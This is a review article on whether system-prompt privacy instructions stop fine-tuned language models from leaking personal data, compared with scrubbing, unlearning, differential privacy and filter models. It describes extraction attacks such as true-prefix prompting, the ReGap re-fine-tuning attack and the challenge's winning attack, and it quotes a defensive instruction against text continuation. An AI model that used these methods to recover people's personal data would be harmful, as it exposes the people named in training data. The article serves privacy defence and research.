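# System prompts that tell a model to withhold personal data, compared with training-based defences

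## How does fine-tuning leave personal data in a model, and how is leakage measured?

A system prompt is text that the deployer of a language model places before the user's messages to set how the model should behave, including its tone, subject and limits. Some deployers add a privacy instruction, which tells the model to withhold personal data. Personal data, called "personally identifiable information" (PII) in the technical literature, is information that identifies a person or that someone could tie to one, such as a name, an email address or a date of birth. A privacy instruction takes almost no effort to write. The alternatives take more effort because they change the training data, the training procedure or the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

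The problem arises mostly with fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the same style. The model reproduces the form and vocabulary of those letters, but sometimes also their content, so a user who enters the right prompt may get back a real patient's name.

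### What fine-tuning stores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next; a program picks one, appends it and repeats the step. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens that really came next in the training text receive more probability. For a chat model, Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, write the quantity that fine-tuning minimises as

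$$L(\theta) = -\log f_\theta(r \mid c, i)$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $i$ for the user's message, $r$ for the response in the dataset, and $c$ for the context, which may include a system prompt or retrieved documents. The loss $L$ falls when the model gives $r$ more probability, whether $r$ contains a useful phrase or a phone number. The loss does not directly reward the model for predicting personal data that appears only in the user's message, but such data can still be extracted. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied names that were never part of the desired answer and extracted some of them.

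A model memorises training text when it stores specific text in its weights and can later reproduce it. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) contrasts this with learning patterns that generalise. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model first learns what its training examples have in common, and learns what is unique to each example only later, if training continues. The paper shows this with synthetic job-application dossiers. The model had to produce each applicant's "portal number", which followed from six details in the dossier by a rule the text never stated. When the rule was easy, the model could derive the numbers after a few epochs (passes through the dataset) and memorised almost nothing. Memorisation rose when the rule was too hard to find, because the model could then lower its loss only by linking each number to the applicant's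 name and ID.

Real phone numbers and email addresses resemble the hard rule, since the surrounding text does little to predict them. Longer training, a higher learning rate (bigger adjustments at each step) and a smaller dataset all increased memorisation in these experiments. Stopping training when the loss on held-out examples reached its minimum, the usual remedy for overfitting, removed much of the memorisation. It helped least with the sensitive data, because the ordinary text in a dataset determines when that minimum comes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested an extreme case in which 1 percent of the training examples asked for an applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit figure absent from the dossier. The model memorised those numbers far more strongly in the mixture than when it trained on them alone, because the easy majority kept the held-out loss improving and each extra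 epoch exposed the model to the numbers again. A falling held-out loss is therefore no evidence that a model is not memorising personal data.

Personal data can also reach a model's output without any memorisation. If a clinic's assistant has a patient's file in its prompt, the model can copy the name from there. This is in-context data, meaning personal data the model can read in its prompt, memory or retrieved documents. The dossiers make the difference easy to test. With the dossier in the prompt, the model can read the applicant's phone number there. If the prompt contains only the name and application ID, a correct number has to come from the weights or from a lucky guess. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call this second condition "closed book".

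A deployer can delete a file from the prompt, but data in the weights stays until somebody changes the weights. A privacy instruction might work well for data in the prompt and badly for data in the weights, so a test on the first is poor evidence about the second. Every experiment in the rest of this section concerns data in the weights, and none of the leakage rates below comes from a test of a privacy instruction.

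### Where a defence can act

*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) divides the path from private records to a public service into curating the dataset, training a model on it, and deploying the model behind an interface. Before training, scrubbing software finds personal data in the dataset and masks it. During training, differential privacy clips each record's contribution to an update and adds noise, so that no single record can change the resulting model much.

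Other methods work on a model that has already been fine-tuned. Unlearning trains it further so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Preference training uses pairs of answers to shift the model towards the one with the personal data masked. Some researchers edit the network directly; *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026), for example, prunes neurons associated with private data. All of these are training-based defences in the broad sense that they change the data, the procedure or the weights, whereas a prompt-based defence changes only what the model reads at run time.

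Removing personal data from a model is different from suppressing its output. Scrubbing keeps a name out of the weights if the software recognises it as a name. A privacy instruction does not change the weights. Furukawa and Oprea say that run-time defences in general limit what comes out through the interface but do not remove the memorised association. Unlearning does change the weights, but *Prune the Leaky Neurons* cites several studies in which supposedly forgotten information came back after later changes to the model.

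Suppression can also block less than it appears to. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) describes a 2022 result by Ippolito and colleagues, who built a filter that perfectly blocked word-for-word reproduction of training text, then extracted the memorised content by asking for it in a slightly different style.

Suppression still keeps the name private in practice if outsiders can reach the model only through a chat window that the deployer controls, and if the model follows the instruction to withhold it. Once the weights are public, the instruction protects nobody, because whoever runs the model writes the system prompt.

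### The true-prefix attack

An extraction attack queries a model so that it outputs personal data from its training set. The version that recurs most in this literature is the true-prefix attack: the tester gives the model the exact text that preceded a piece of personal data in training and checks whether the model completes it. Szep and colleagues count a piece of personal data $s$, $N$ tokens long, as extractable when

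$$s = \underset{s' :\, |s'| = N}{\arg\max}\; f_\theta(s' \mid c)$$

In this formula, $c$ is the true prefix, $s'$ runs over all possible continuations of $N$ tokens, and $f_\theta(s' \mid c)$ is the probability the model assigns to $s'$ given that prefix. So the name counts as extractable if it is the most likely of these continuations.

An invented record from a hospital's fine-tuning set reads: "Discharge summary. Hip replacement, left side, 3 May. No complications. Patient: Marta Lindqvist, born 14 March 1961." The prefix $c$ is everything up to and including "Patient:", and the target $s$ is "Marta Lindqvist". If the name splits into four tokens, "Mar", "ta", "Lind" and "qvist", the model might give them probabilities of 0.02, 0.3, 0.001 and 0.5 before fine-tuning, each conditional on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole name is their product, 0.000003. After fine-tuning,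 the probabilities might be 0.6, 0.98, 0.7 and 0.99, with a product of about 0.41. No other continuation can be as probable, so the attack succeeds.

The attacker in this scenario holds a copy of the record with the name blanked out. This assumption is strong but plausible, since hospitals do share anonymised records. Szep and colleagues treat it as a worst case. They also ran an "enhanced" version that supplies the first letter of the name. Success rose sharply as the prefix grew from 25 to 50 tokens and only slightly after that, so they used 50 for most tests. They also tried more elaborate prompting attacks and found that the true-prefix figure was roughly a lower bound on what an attacker could get.

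Adding a privacy instruction $p$ to the prompt means the model computes $f_\theta(s' \mid p, c)$ instead of $f_\theta(s' \mid c)$, with the same $\theta$. To protect Marta Lindqvist, the instruction must lower the probability of those four tokens from some way above the prefix, even though fine-tuning has adjusted the weights to raise it.

### From one name to a leakage rate

Testers repeat the attack on many pieces of personal data and report the attack success rate, which is the share that the attack recovers. This rate depends heavily on choices that are rarely stated alongside the headline figure.

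One such choice is how to generate the continuation. Scoring every string of four tokens is infeasible, so testers approximate. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step. It gives the same answer every time, which makes results easy to compare, but it can miss a memorised name. Suppose "An" has a probability of 0.40 as the first token, spread over dozens of patients named Anna or Andreas, while "Mar" has 0.35 and almost always leads to Marta Lindqvist. Greedy decoding picks "An" and so misses Marta Lindqvist, although hers may be the most likely full name. Repeated sampling instead generates many continuations, drawing each token in proportion to its probability. If a name has probability $p$ on a single draw, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ draws is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p$ at 5 percent and the 32 draws per prefix that Szep and colleagues used, that chance is about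 81 percent. A defence can therefore show no leakage under greedy decoding even though 32 samples would probably reveal a name.

Attacks can also be untargeted, seeking anyone's personal data from the training set, or targeted, seeking the correct address for a particular person. Lukas and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker starts with. In extraction, the attacker has only access to the model. In reconstruction, the attacker also has a sentence with the personal data masked. In inference, the attacker has the masked sentence and a list of candidates that includes the right answer. Success in one setting does not imply success in the others. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* cites work by Sander and colleagues in which the degree of word-for-word memorisation did not reliably predict whether plain questions would reveal the information.

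A model can also produce a patient's name by chance. Szep and colleagues ran their attack on models that had not been trained on the private German hospital records. Before any fine-tuning, Gemma-3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters (individual weights), completed 51 patients' names correctly, presumably because many patients have common names. When Szep and colleagues counted every output that matched any name in the dataset, the same model had 1,183 matches. Anyone who counted only after fine-tuning would mistake all of these matches for leaks. They also found that fine-tuning does not always raise the count above this baseline.

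A prompt can also contain much of the personal data it is meant to extract. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap as the length of the longest string shared by the prompt and the target, divided by the length of the target. They tested multilingual models of up to 13 billion parameters on email addresses and phone numbers from the models' original training corpus. The largest model completed about 1 percent of the addresses, and the prompts for those already contained 90 percent of the address on average, typically through the owner's name or organisation. When they kept only prompts that revealed less than half of the target, the success rate fell to nearly zero. They conclude that earlier work often mistook guessing for memorisation. This is a fair warning about web-scale training, where an address may have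 appeared only once or twice, but it may not apply to fine-tuning, which makes several passes over a small dataset.

So a leakage figure needs a comparison. The simplest subtracts the success rate of the model before fine-tuning from the rate afterwards. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use a stricter one: they split the dataset in half, train one model on each half with the same recipe, and take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two give to a sensitive token,

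$$\log \frac{P_A(w \mid h)}{P_B(w \mid h)}$$

where $w$ is the token, $h$ the text before it, $A$ the model whose half of the data contains the record, and $B$ the model trained on the other half. Both models have seen how the hospital writes its letters, so that part cancels. What remains is the advantage that comes from having trained on this patient's record.

### How much fine-tuning adds

Furukawa and Oprea set out to measure the effect of fine-tuning alone. They took medical and legal questions from Reddit, assigned each to an invented person with a name, email address, city and date of birth, and had a language model extend each exchange with tasks that call for such details, such as drafting an email to the user's doctor. All the personal data was synthetic, so it could not have been in the original model's training data. Each invented person appeared in two or three conversations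 on average. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and stopped at the epoch with the lowest validation loss.

Their attacker wants the details of a named person and can see the probabilities the model gives to tokens, but not the weights. Besides the name, the attacker may have the whole record with personal data removed, a summary or a few keywords about the person's symptoms or dispute, some demographic facts, or only a sense of how the dataset is written. The search method, called COVA, keeps many partial answers instead of committing to one early, which avoids the error that greedy decoding makes in the "An" example. For cities and birth dates, it also subtracts the score that a candidate gets after a generic prefix such as "The date of birth is", so that common answers do not outrank memorised ones. Leakage is measured by Recall@N, the share of attempts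 in which the right answer is among the top N candidates.

On the medical data, an attacker who knew only a name found the right email address among the top five candidates 4.64 percent of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 2.54 percent before it. Among the top fifty, the figures were 15.85 and 7.88 percent. When the attacker had the redacted record, recovery in the top five rose from 0.74 percent before fine-tuning to about 7.4 percent after it. More surprisingly, a prefix that imitated the dataset's format but described a generic complaint, such as a headache, worked about as well as the redacted record, putting the right address in the top fifty 21.10 percent of the time. Recovery of dates of birth never passed 3 percent in any setting.

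These numbers are modest, and Recall@50 overstates the attacker's success, because the attacker still has to work out which of fifty addresses is real. However, the baseline is sound, the dataset is small, and the model was trained in the ordinary way, without excess epochs. The design does favour leakage in one respect, because the personal data is in the assistant's responses, where the loss applies to it directly.

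Bigger models leaked more. When the attacker had a summary of the person's symptoms, fine-tuning changed top-five email recovery by −0.61 percentage points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, +4.78 for the 7-billion one and +13.84 for the 14-billion one. Part of the 13.84-point increase could come from a learning rate that was too high for the largest model, because all three models used the same training configuration. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested models on student essays, the largest memorised the most if every size shared a learning rate, but the least once they lowered its rate. Their models were much smaller than the Qwen models, so this finding does not refute the Qwen result.

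Furukawa and Oprea also found the effect in a closed model. They fine-tuned Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model that customers can reach only through an interface, and attacked it using only names. They had to simplify the attack because the interface reveals probabilities for only the twenty most likely tokens at each step. Email recovery in the top fifty still rose from 5.45 percent before fine-tuning to 13.18 percent after, and city recovery rose from 2.91 to 8.09 percent.

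### Repetition

People in real datasets appear more than once, and a regular patient may appear dozens of times. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) isolated the effect of repetition by planting canaries, test strings that stand in for secrets, in a fine-tuning set. The canaries were 800 different email addresses and phone numbers, each inserted with its preceding text and appearing 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. The attack gave the model the preceding text and used greedy decoding. For each frequency $f$, the extraction rate $E(f)$ is the number of canaries recovered divided by the number tested.

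| Model | 1× | 2× | 5× | 10× | 20× | 50× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

Each column uses different canaries, so some groups might have been easier to memorise. Noor and colleagues tested this by repeating the same 50 canaries at increasing frequencies on Gemma-2-2B. Extraction rose from zero when each canary appeared once to 36 percent at five appearances, 90 percent at ten and 98 percent at fifty, so repetition itself caused the increase. Taking ten random samples per canary instead of one greedy answer gave much the same curves.

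Training settings affected leakage more than the choice of model did. The table compares four models trained with matched settings, but in a separate audit in the same paper, Noor and colleagues gave each model the settings that suited its tasks best. The share of canaries extracted at ten repetitions then rose from 1.1 to 93.6 percent for Gemma-3-1B and from zero to 95.8 percent for VaultGemma. Even for canaries that appeared once, the share was about 30 percent in Gemma-3-1B, with a wide spread between runs. Google had pretrained VaultGemma under differential privacy, but this did not protect data added later.

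Other studies find a weaker link between repetition and leakage. In the hospital letters of Szep and colleagues, the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often the model output it. Furukawa and Oprea saw no consistent trend, though few of their invented people appeared even ten times. Differences in experimental set-up probably explain much of the disagreement. Noor and colleagues repeated a secret after the same words each time, trained the model to output it, and then prompted the model with those words to extract it. In a hospital archive, the text around a patient's name differs from letter to letter, and the training task may never require the model to output the name.

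Noor and colleagues also tested whether statistics that take less effort to compute could replace extraction. Several such statistics, called membership scores, indicate whether a model trained on a given example. In the separate audit, one of these scores distinguished canaries from unseen strings almost perfectly for three of the four undefended models. The same score was little better than chance at predicting which canaries an attacker would recover (0.544 over all models without differential privacy, where 0.5 is chance). Membership scores are therefore useful for detecting that training left a trace, but testers have to attempt extraction to find out whose phone number a model will reveal.

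### Later training and older data

A leakage test measures only one set of weights, and further fine-tuning changes those weights. Customers fine-tune models that others have already fine-tuned, often without knowing what data was used. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this later training can make a model output personal data that had become hard to extract.

Researchers tested an attack called ReGap on six small models. They first trained the models on links between people and email addresses from the Enron corpus, an archive of the bankrupt energy company's mail that US regulators made public. They then trained the models on Wikipedia text, which lowered the share of addresses the models would reproduce. The attacker starts with one of these retrained models and no genuine records. In ReGap, the attacker prompts the model for email addresses, keeps the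 fifty answers to which the model gives the highest probability, right or wrong, and fine-tunes the model on them. This raised the share of 100 target addresses recovered by 6 to 21 percentage points across the six models, with the largest gain in GPT-2 Medium, from 42 to 63 percent.

To test whether the extra training had merely taught the model how Enron addresses look, Li and colleagues applied the same trained changes to a matching model that had never seen the 100 targets. That model guessed 13 percent of the addresses both before and after the changes. The gain therefore depended on what the first model had stored earlier, even though it had stopped producing many of the addresses on request. The gain also persisted in the two models they retested with a set of people who appeared in neither the memorised data nor the targets. GPT-2 Medium still reached 57 percent.

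The attack requires permission to fine-tune the model and some knowledge of the format of the data. It weakened sharply when the link between person and secret was random, which suggests that it partly depends on the regular format of company addresses. It also recovered data that had merely faded more easily than data that someone had tried to remove. Where Li and colleagues had applied an unlearning method aimed at the targets, ReGap added almost nothing (71.0 to 71.3 percent in one setting, no change from 32.0 percent in a stricter one).

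Fine-tuning may increase leakage even without an attacker. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained three chat models on about a thousand factual questions with no personal data in them, rewarding correct answers. They then asked for the addresses of 200 Enron employees, after excluding every address that could be guessed from the person's name by an obvious pattern. On DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the three, the share of addresses recovered within several attempts per name rose from 15.5 to 37.0 percent. None of the models produced any of the 100 fictional addresses used as decoys, so the increase did not come from freer guessing. The models had learned the employees' addresses in their original training, not from fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 8.78 percent of the requests both before and after the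 extra training, so a release check that counted refusals would not have detected the increase.

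## Does a privacy instruction stop a fine-tuned model from reciting personal data?

The most direct published test comes from the 2024 LLM Privacy Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in which some teams tried to extract personal data from language models and others tried to stop them. One defending team, from the Japanese company Mitsubishi Electric, cut the success rate of the organisers' attack from 3.91 to 0.06 percent. The personal data was in the model's weights, and most of the drop came when the team added a system prompt. But the team changed something else at the same step and never tested the prompt alone, so the result is weaker evidence for privacy instructions than it first appears.

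### The challenge and its attack

The organisers of the LLM Privacy Challenge fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, on synthetic conversations that mention names, places and dates. According to the challenge's *Starting Kit for LLMPC Blue Team*, defending teams had to assume that attackers had the training conversations with the personal data masked. Each team submitted a short paper and a function that takes a user's text and returns the model's answer, so defenders controlled everything around the user's text, including the system prompt. They could also retrain the model, as long as this did not much reduce its general ability.

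The starting kit's baseline is a true-prefix attack, which prompts the model with the training text that comes before each masked item. In one training conversation the prefix ends with "My name is", and the attack succeeds if the model continues with "David Klein". The organisers' run recovered 775 of 19,337 items, or 4.01 percent. Mitsubishi Electric's run of the same attack recovered 756. The gap of 19 gives a rough idea of how much the count can vary between runs without any defence.

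### Retraining first, then the prompt

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe two measures in *MEL-PETs Defense for the NeurIPS 2024 LLM Privacy Challenge Blue Team Track*. They first fine-tuned the model again on the masked conversations, hoping it would write a placeholder such as "[NAME-1]" where it had previously learned to write a name. They call this unlearning, and it took less than two hours on one graphics processor.

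They then put an 83-token system prompt in front of the user's text. The prompt tells the model to be cautious and warns that users may ask it to continue a text in order to reveal names, locations, dates, phone numbers or emails. It ends with "Never do the text continuation job, even you are asked!!!"

| Type of data | Items | Leaks, undefended | Leaks after retraining | Leaks with retraining and system prompt |
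|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 11,984 | 101 (0.84%) | 41 (0.34%) | 3 (0.03%) |
| Locations | 6,286 | 272 (4.33%) | 154 (2.45%) | 8 (0.13%) |
| Dates | 1,024 | 375 (36.62%) | 374 (36.52%) | 1 (0.10%) |
| Phone numbers | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Vehicle IDs | 16 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Emails, URLs, accounts | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 19,337 | 756 (3.91%) | 577 (2.98%) | 12 (0.06%) |

Retraining prevented 179 leaks, and the prompt, added last, prevented another 565, or 76 percent of the 744 prevented in total. Much of the prompt's share comes from dates, which make up about 5 percent of the items but half of the leaks. Retraining prevented almost no date leaks. Excluding dates, retraining prevented 178 leaks and the prompt prevented 192. These counts also depend on the order, because the prompt could only stop leaks that remained after retraining. If the prompt had come first, it might have stopped many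 of those 178 leaks too.

It is unclear why the dates leaked so readily, but many may have been easy to guess. The dataset's labels are loose. In the conversation with David Klein, the masked "location" is "local farmers", and a masked "date" could be as predictable as a weekday. Liu and colleagues do not report running the attack on Llama 3.1 without the challenge fine-tuning, so their figures do not distinguish memorised dates from lucky guesses. If most were guesses, the fall to 0.10 percent means that the model stopped completing sentences, not that it withheld dates it had memorised. The undefended model also leaked all six phone numbers. Guessing is a less likely explanation for those, but six is too few to support a conclusion.

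With the combined defence, the average score on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, rose from 61.11 to 62.52. Scores rose slightly in science and engineering (55.07 to 56.03), social sciences (70.65 to 71.89), humanities (53.67 to 55.94) and the remaining subjects (68.48 to 69.22). Liu and colleagues suggest that the retraining caused the gain, but they did not score the two measures separately. MMLU is also a lenient test of this defence, because answering multiple-choice questions does not involve continuing a passage. If a company had fine-tuned its model to finish half-written letters, a ban on continuing text could make the model useless for that task without lowering its MMLU score.

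### What else changed at the last step

With the full defence in place, the probability of a target $s$ after the prefix $c$ becomes

$$f_{\theta'}(s \mid p, c, e)$$

Here $\theta'$ stands for the retrained weights, $p$ for the system prompt and $e$ for a marker that closes the user's turn. Liu and colleagues included the marker because, they write, it helps prevent automatic continuation when the user has not asked for any.

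The end-of-turn marker could have a large effect by itself. After "My name is", the natural next token is a name. If the marker closes the turn there, the natural next token instead begins a reply, perhaps a greeting or a question. A true-prefix attack works best when the target directly follows the prefix, as it did in training, but the marker separates them whatever the system prompt contains.

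The closing marker may also have helped the retraining take effect. Liu and colleagues hoped the retrained model would mask personal data when a query used the chat format of the original fine-tuning. A bare prefix without the closing marker departs from that format. Some of the 565 leaks may therefore have stopped because adding the marker made the input more like the conversations on which the model had learned to write placeholders.

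The paper reports results for three of the eight possible combinations of retraining, system prompt and marker: none of them, retraining alone, and all three together. It does not report results for the original fine-tuned model with only the system prompt, the combination that would answer this section's question.

The instruction's wording also limits what the test shows, because it forbids text continuation, the method used in the organisers' attack. A user who asks for David Klein's phone number is not asking the model to continue text, and Liu and colleagues did not test attacks of that kind. They acknowledge that an attacker might write a prompt that gets round the instruction. Their instruction is close to a filter for one known attack, and a general instruction to withhold personal data could do better or worse.

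The baseline attack was also simple. A company account, AntTech's *Ant Group's Morse & ARCLab Wins Both Attack and Defense Tracks*, reports that the winning team in the attack track recovered 23.3 percent of its targets from the Llama 3.1 8B model it was given. The team collected several candidate answers and kept the one with the highest probability under the model. The two tracks may have used differently fine-tuned models, so this figure can't be compared directly with the baseline's 4 percent. Nobody has reported how well the Mitsubishi Electric defence withstands an attack of that strength.

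All these leakage figures come from the development conversations, and Liu and colleagues had used masked versions of the same conversations for the retraining. The retraining might help less on the separate test portion, which the organisers withheld. This is less of a concern for the system prompt, which does not depend on having seen particular records.

### Prompt-only tests of data in the conversation

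Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test an instruction with no other defence, but the secret is text in the model's context. In *Sanitize Your Responses* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an attacker asked a model to repeat what an earlier user had told it. Averaged over four models, an instruction cut the share of information recovered from 28.78 to 12.75 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the model on which the challenge was based, the share barely fell, from 49.23 to 48.33 percent.

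That does not contradict the Mitsubishi Electric result, because the data was in a different place and the instructions were worded differently. But it makes it less likely that an 83-token instruction alone removed 98 percent of the leaks left after retraining. Studies of hidden system prompts also give mixed results. *Just Ask* (2026) found that a generic "do not reveal" instruction reduced extraction quality by only 6.0 percent on average, while in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) an instruction weakened some attacks and not others.

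### The other challenge entries

The competition results do not show how much the prompt contributed. MERL, Mitsubishi Electric's research arm, states in *Software & Data Downloads* that its entry won third place among the defences. NeurIPS's *Blue-Team 1st Winner* (2024) and *Blue-Team 2nd Winner* (2024) name the teams ExpertNeurons and TestRun, respectively, but give no scores. According to the starting kit, experts would review and rate the papers, and NeurIPS (2024) lists efficiency among the criteria alongside attack accuracy and the effectiveness of defences, so third place is not an independent measurement of the 0.06 percent figure.

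Nambiar, Hegde and Cohen of New York University used only retraining on the same fine-tuned model in *Sythethic Fine-Tuning as a Defense Mechanism in Large Language Model PII Attacks*. In one version, they wrote 50 examples with invented names, places and dates and fine-tuned the model on them, hoping to overwrite the original details. In the other, they replaced each sensitive item with the placeholder "[private data]". Both runs lasted up to 50 epochs. The attack success rate fell during training and ended much lower with the placeholder than with invented details. Answers to a set of reading-comprehension questions became slightly less similar to the reference answers.

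These rates are not directly comparable with Mitsubishi Electric's, because Nambiar and colleagues measured success on the first 50 prompts for which the attack had worked on the undefended model, so their starting point is close to 100 percent by construction. The Mitsubishi Electric figures can be recalculated in the same way. Of the 756 items that leaked at first, at most 577 (76 percent) still leaked after retraining, and at most 12 (1.6 percent) leaked under the full defence. The New York figures are also ambiguous. The paper describes the attack's success as the rate at which prompts extract "synthetic data", matched against identifiers from "the synthetic dataset". That could mean the challenge's own conversations, which were synthetic too, or the replacement details the team had invented. The figures measure protection of the original data only if it means the conversations.

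Ant Group's defence used no instruction. AntTech reports that the team cleaned and synthesised training data, which reduced the success of the organisers' attack by 30.6 percent. Mitsubishi Electric's retraining alone reduced it by 24 percent. The full Mitsubishi Electric defence reduced it by 98 percent, so something in the last step was very effective against this attack. The published results do not show whether it was the instruction or the marker.

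### Instructions against data from the original training

Before the challenge, researchers had tested instructions alone on facts that models learned in their original training. *Can Language Models be Instructed to Protect Personal Information?* (Chen, Mendes and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first such benchmark, PrivQA, which has 4,678 text questions and 2,000 questions about images. Public figures with Wikipedia entries stand in for private people. The instruction names a group to protect, such as Italian citizens, or a kind of information, such as a person's profession. The model should decline the questions the instruction covers and answer all others.

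Chen and colleagues combine two rates into one score. Sensitivity is the share of protected questions that the model declines, and specificity is the share of permitted questions that it answers:

$$\text{protection score} = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{\text{sensitivity}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{specificity}}}$$

With a plain instruction, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 32.8 percent for protected groups and 55.2 percent for protected kinds of information. These scores reflect both how often a model declines protected questions and how often it answers permitted ones, so they are not leakage rates. A model that declined 20 percent of protected questions and answered 90 percent of permitted ones would score about 33 percent, the same as one that declined 90 percent of protected questions and answered 20 percent of permitted ones, although the second model would leak far less.

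GPT-3.5 did better when the procedure had several stages. It first answered, then checked the question and its answer against the instruction, and finally reconsidered its decision when asked "Are you sure?" When the instruction protected groups of people, accuracy fell by 76 percent on protected questions and 13 percent on permitted ones. When it protected kinds of information, accuracy fell by 87 and 11 percent. The last stage made results worse for Llama 2 70B, which often apologised and reversed its earlier decision.

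Protection also depended on how famous a person was. Under the staged procedure, GPT-3.5 declined about 80 percent of protected questions about the people with the most-read Wikipedia pages and about 20 percent of those about the people with the least-read pages. For GPT-4, the shares were 100 and 60 percent. Chen and colleagues think this is because obscure people appear rarely in the training data. A rule about Italians works only if the model can identify somebody as Italian. A rule against giving out any patient's name doesn't depend on identifying such traits, so a hospital with a fine-tuned model might avoid this weakness unless it wanted to protect only some patients.

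Chen and colleagues also compared the staged instruction with model editing, which changes individual facts in the weights. They used an editing method called ROME to remove what Llama 2 7B had learned about Italian citizens. As the number of edits rose towards 100, the protection score fell to zero and the model could hardly answer any question, protected or not. With the staged instruction, the score stayed at about 70 percent. This favours instructions when a rule covers a whole category of people, though the comparison included only one editing method, from 2022. Chen and colleagues also report that simple jailbreaks easily bypassed the instructions. All the models they tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are mostly of historical interest.

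Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) make a cleaner comparison between a prompt and no prompt in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, though they study training text in general, not personal data in particular. They gave chat models ordinary writing tasks, without trying to extract anything, and measured the overlap rate, which is the share of output characters that belong to a string of at least 50 characters found word for word in a 10-terabyte collection of web text. To test whether a system prompt could reduce this overlap, they added one to 220 of their prompts, which asked for such things as tutorials, encyclopedia articles and recommendation letters, without changing the models' weights.

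One system prompt told the models to write something completely original that nobody could find by searching for a few of its words. It lowered the overlap rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 models from about 16 to 6 percent, and that of the GPT and Claude models by at least 3 percentage points. The longest copied passages became shorter, but the models still sometimes reproduced strings of 600 to 700 characters. These rare cases matter more for privacy than the average does, because a single recited record can harm the person it describes.

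The overlap rate is an imperfect stand-in for personal data. Many 50-character matches are stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which a model can reword without losing anything, but it can't reword a phone number. Phone numbers are also much shorter than 50 characters, so a model could recite one without affecting the overlap rate.

Aerni and colleagues included a control that the Mitsubishi Electric test lacks. They tried a second system prompt, adapted from the one Anthropic used for its Claude chatbot, which describes a general assistant and does not ask for originality. This prompt also reduced overlap a little, but had no effect on strings longer than about 100 characters. Some of the benefit of a privacy instruction could therefore come from simply having a system prompt. A good test would compare the instruction with both a neutral system prompt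 and no system prompt.

### Giving the instruction to a second model

A deployer can also leave the fine-tuned model's prompt unchanged and put the instruction in another model that checks the traffic. Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues (2025) did this in *CTIGuardian* for cyber threat intelligence, the reports that security teams write about attacks and attackers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for 14 epochs on each of two collections, one of 5,093 records and one of 12,945. Their attacker has a masked copy of the training text, as in the challenge, and uses pieces of it as prefixes.

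The two undefended models revealed between 12 and 22 percent of the sensitive items, depending on the type. Email addresses, the type closest to personal data, leaked at 13.64 and 12.90 percent. The other types were IP addresses, domain names, port numbers and software versions. Port numbers and software versions had some of the highest rates, which Batan Arachchige and colleagues suggest is because common values such as port 80 occur in many records. It is at least as plausible that the model guessed port 80, and the paper gives no leakage rate for the model before fine-tuning.

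In this defence, the second model first reads the user's prompt and decides whether it seeks sensitive data, guided by a handful of worked examples. These cover open requests, attempts to have the model complete a partial address, and requests presented as academic work. If the prompt looks harmful, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers, and the second model rewrites the answer to remove the sensitive items. Rewriting is necessary because some harmless-looking prompts also trigger leaks and the first check makes mistakes. On samples of 1,000 prompts from each collection, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini missed 10.43 and 4.29 percent of the harmful ones, and the smaller open model Mistral 7B missed 20.12 and 16.77 percent.

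With both checks in place, no email or IP addresses leaked in either collection, whichever model ran them. Averaged over all data types, leakage in the two collections fell by 92 and 94 percent with GPT-4o mini, and by 73 and 71 percent with Mistral. The highest remaining leakage was for software versions with Mistral, at about 10 percent in both collections. These counts include only exact matches with the training data, so they exclude any address that leaked with altered spelling.

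This arrangement has an advantage over a system prompt because it does not depend on the fine-tuned model obeying an instruction. The second model has not trained on the private reports and only has to recognise that a string is an email address. But Batan Arachchige and colleagues did not test a privacy instruction in the fine-tuned model's own system prompt, so their work does not fill the gap in the Mitsubishi Electric results.

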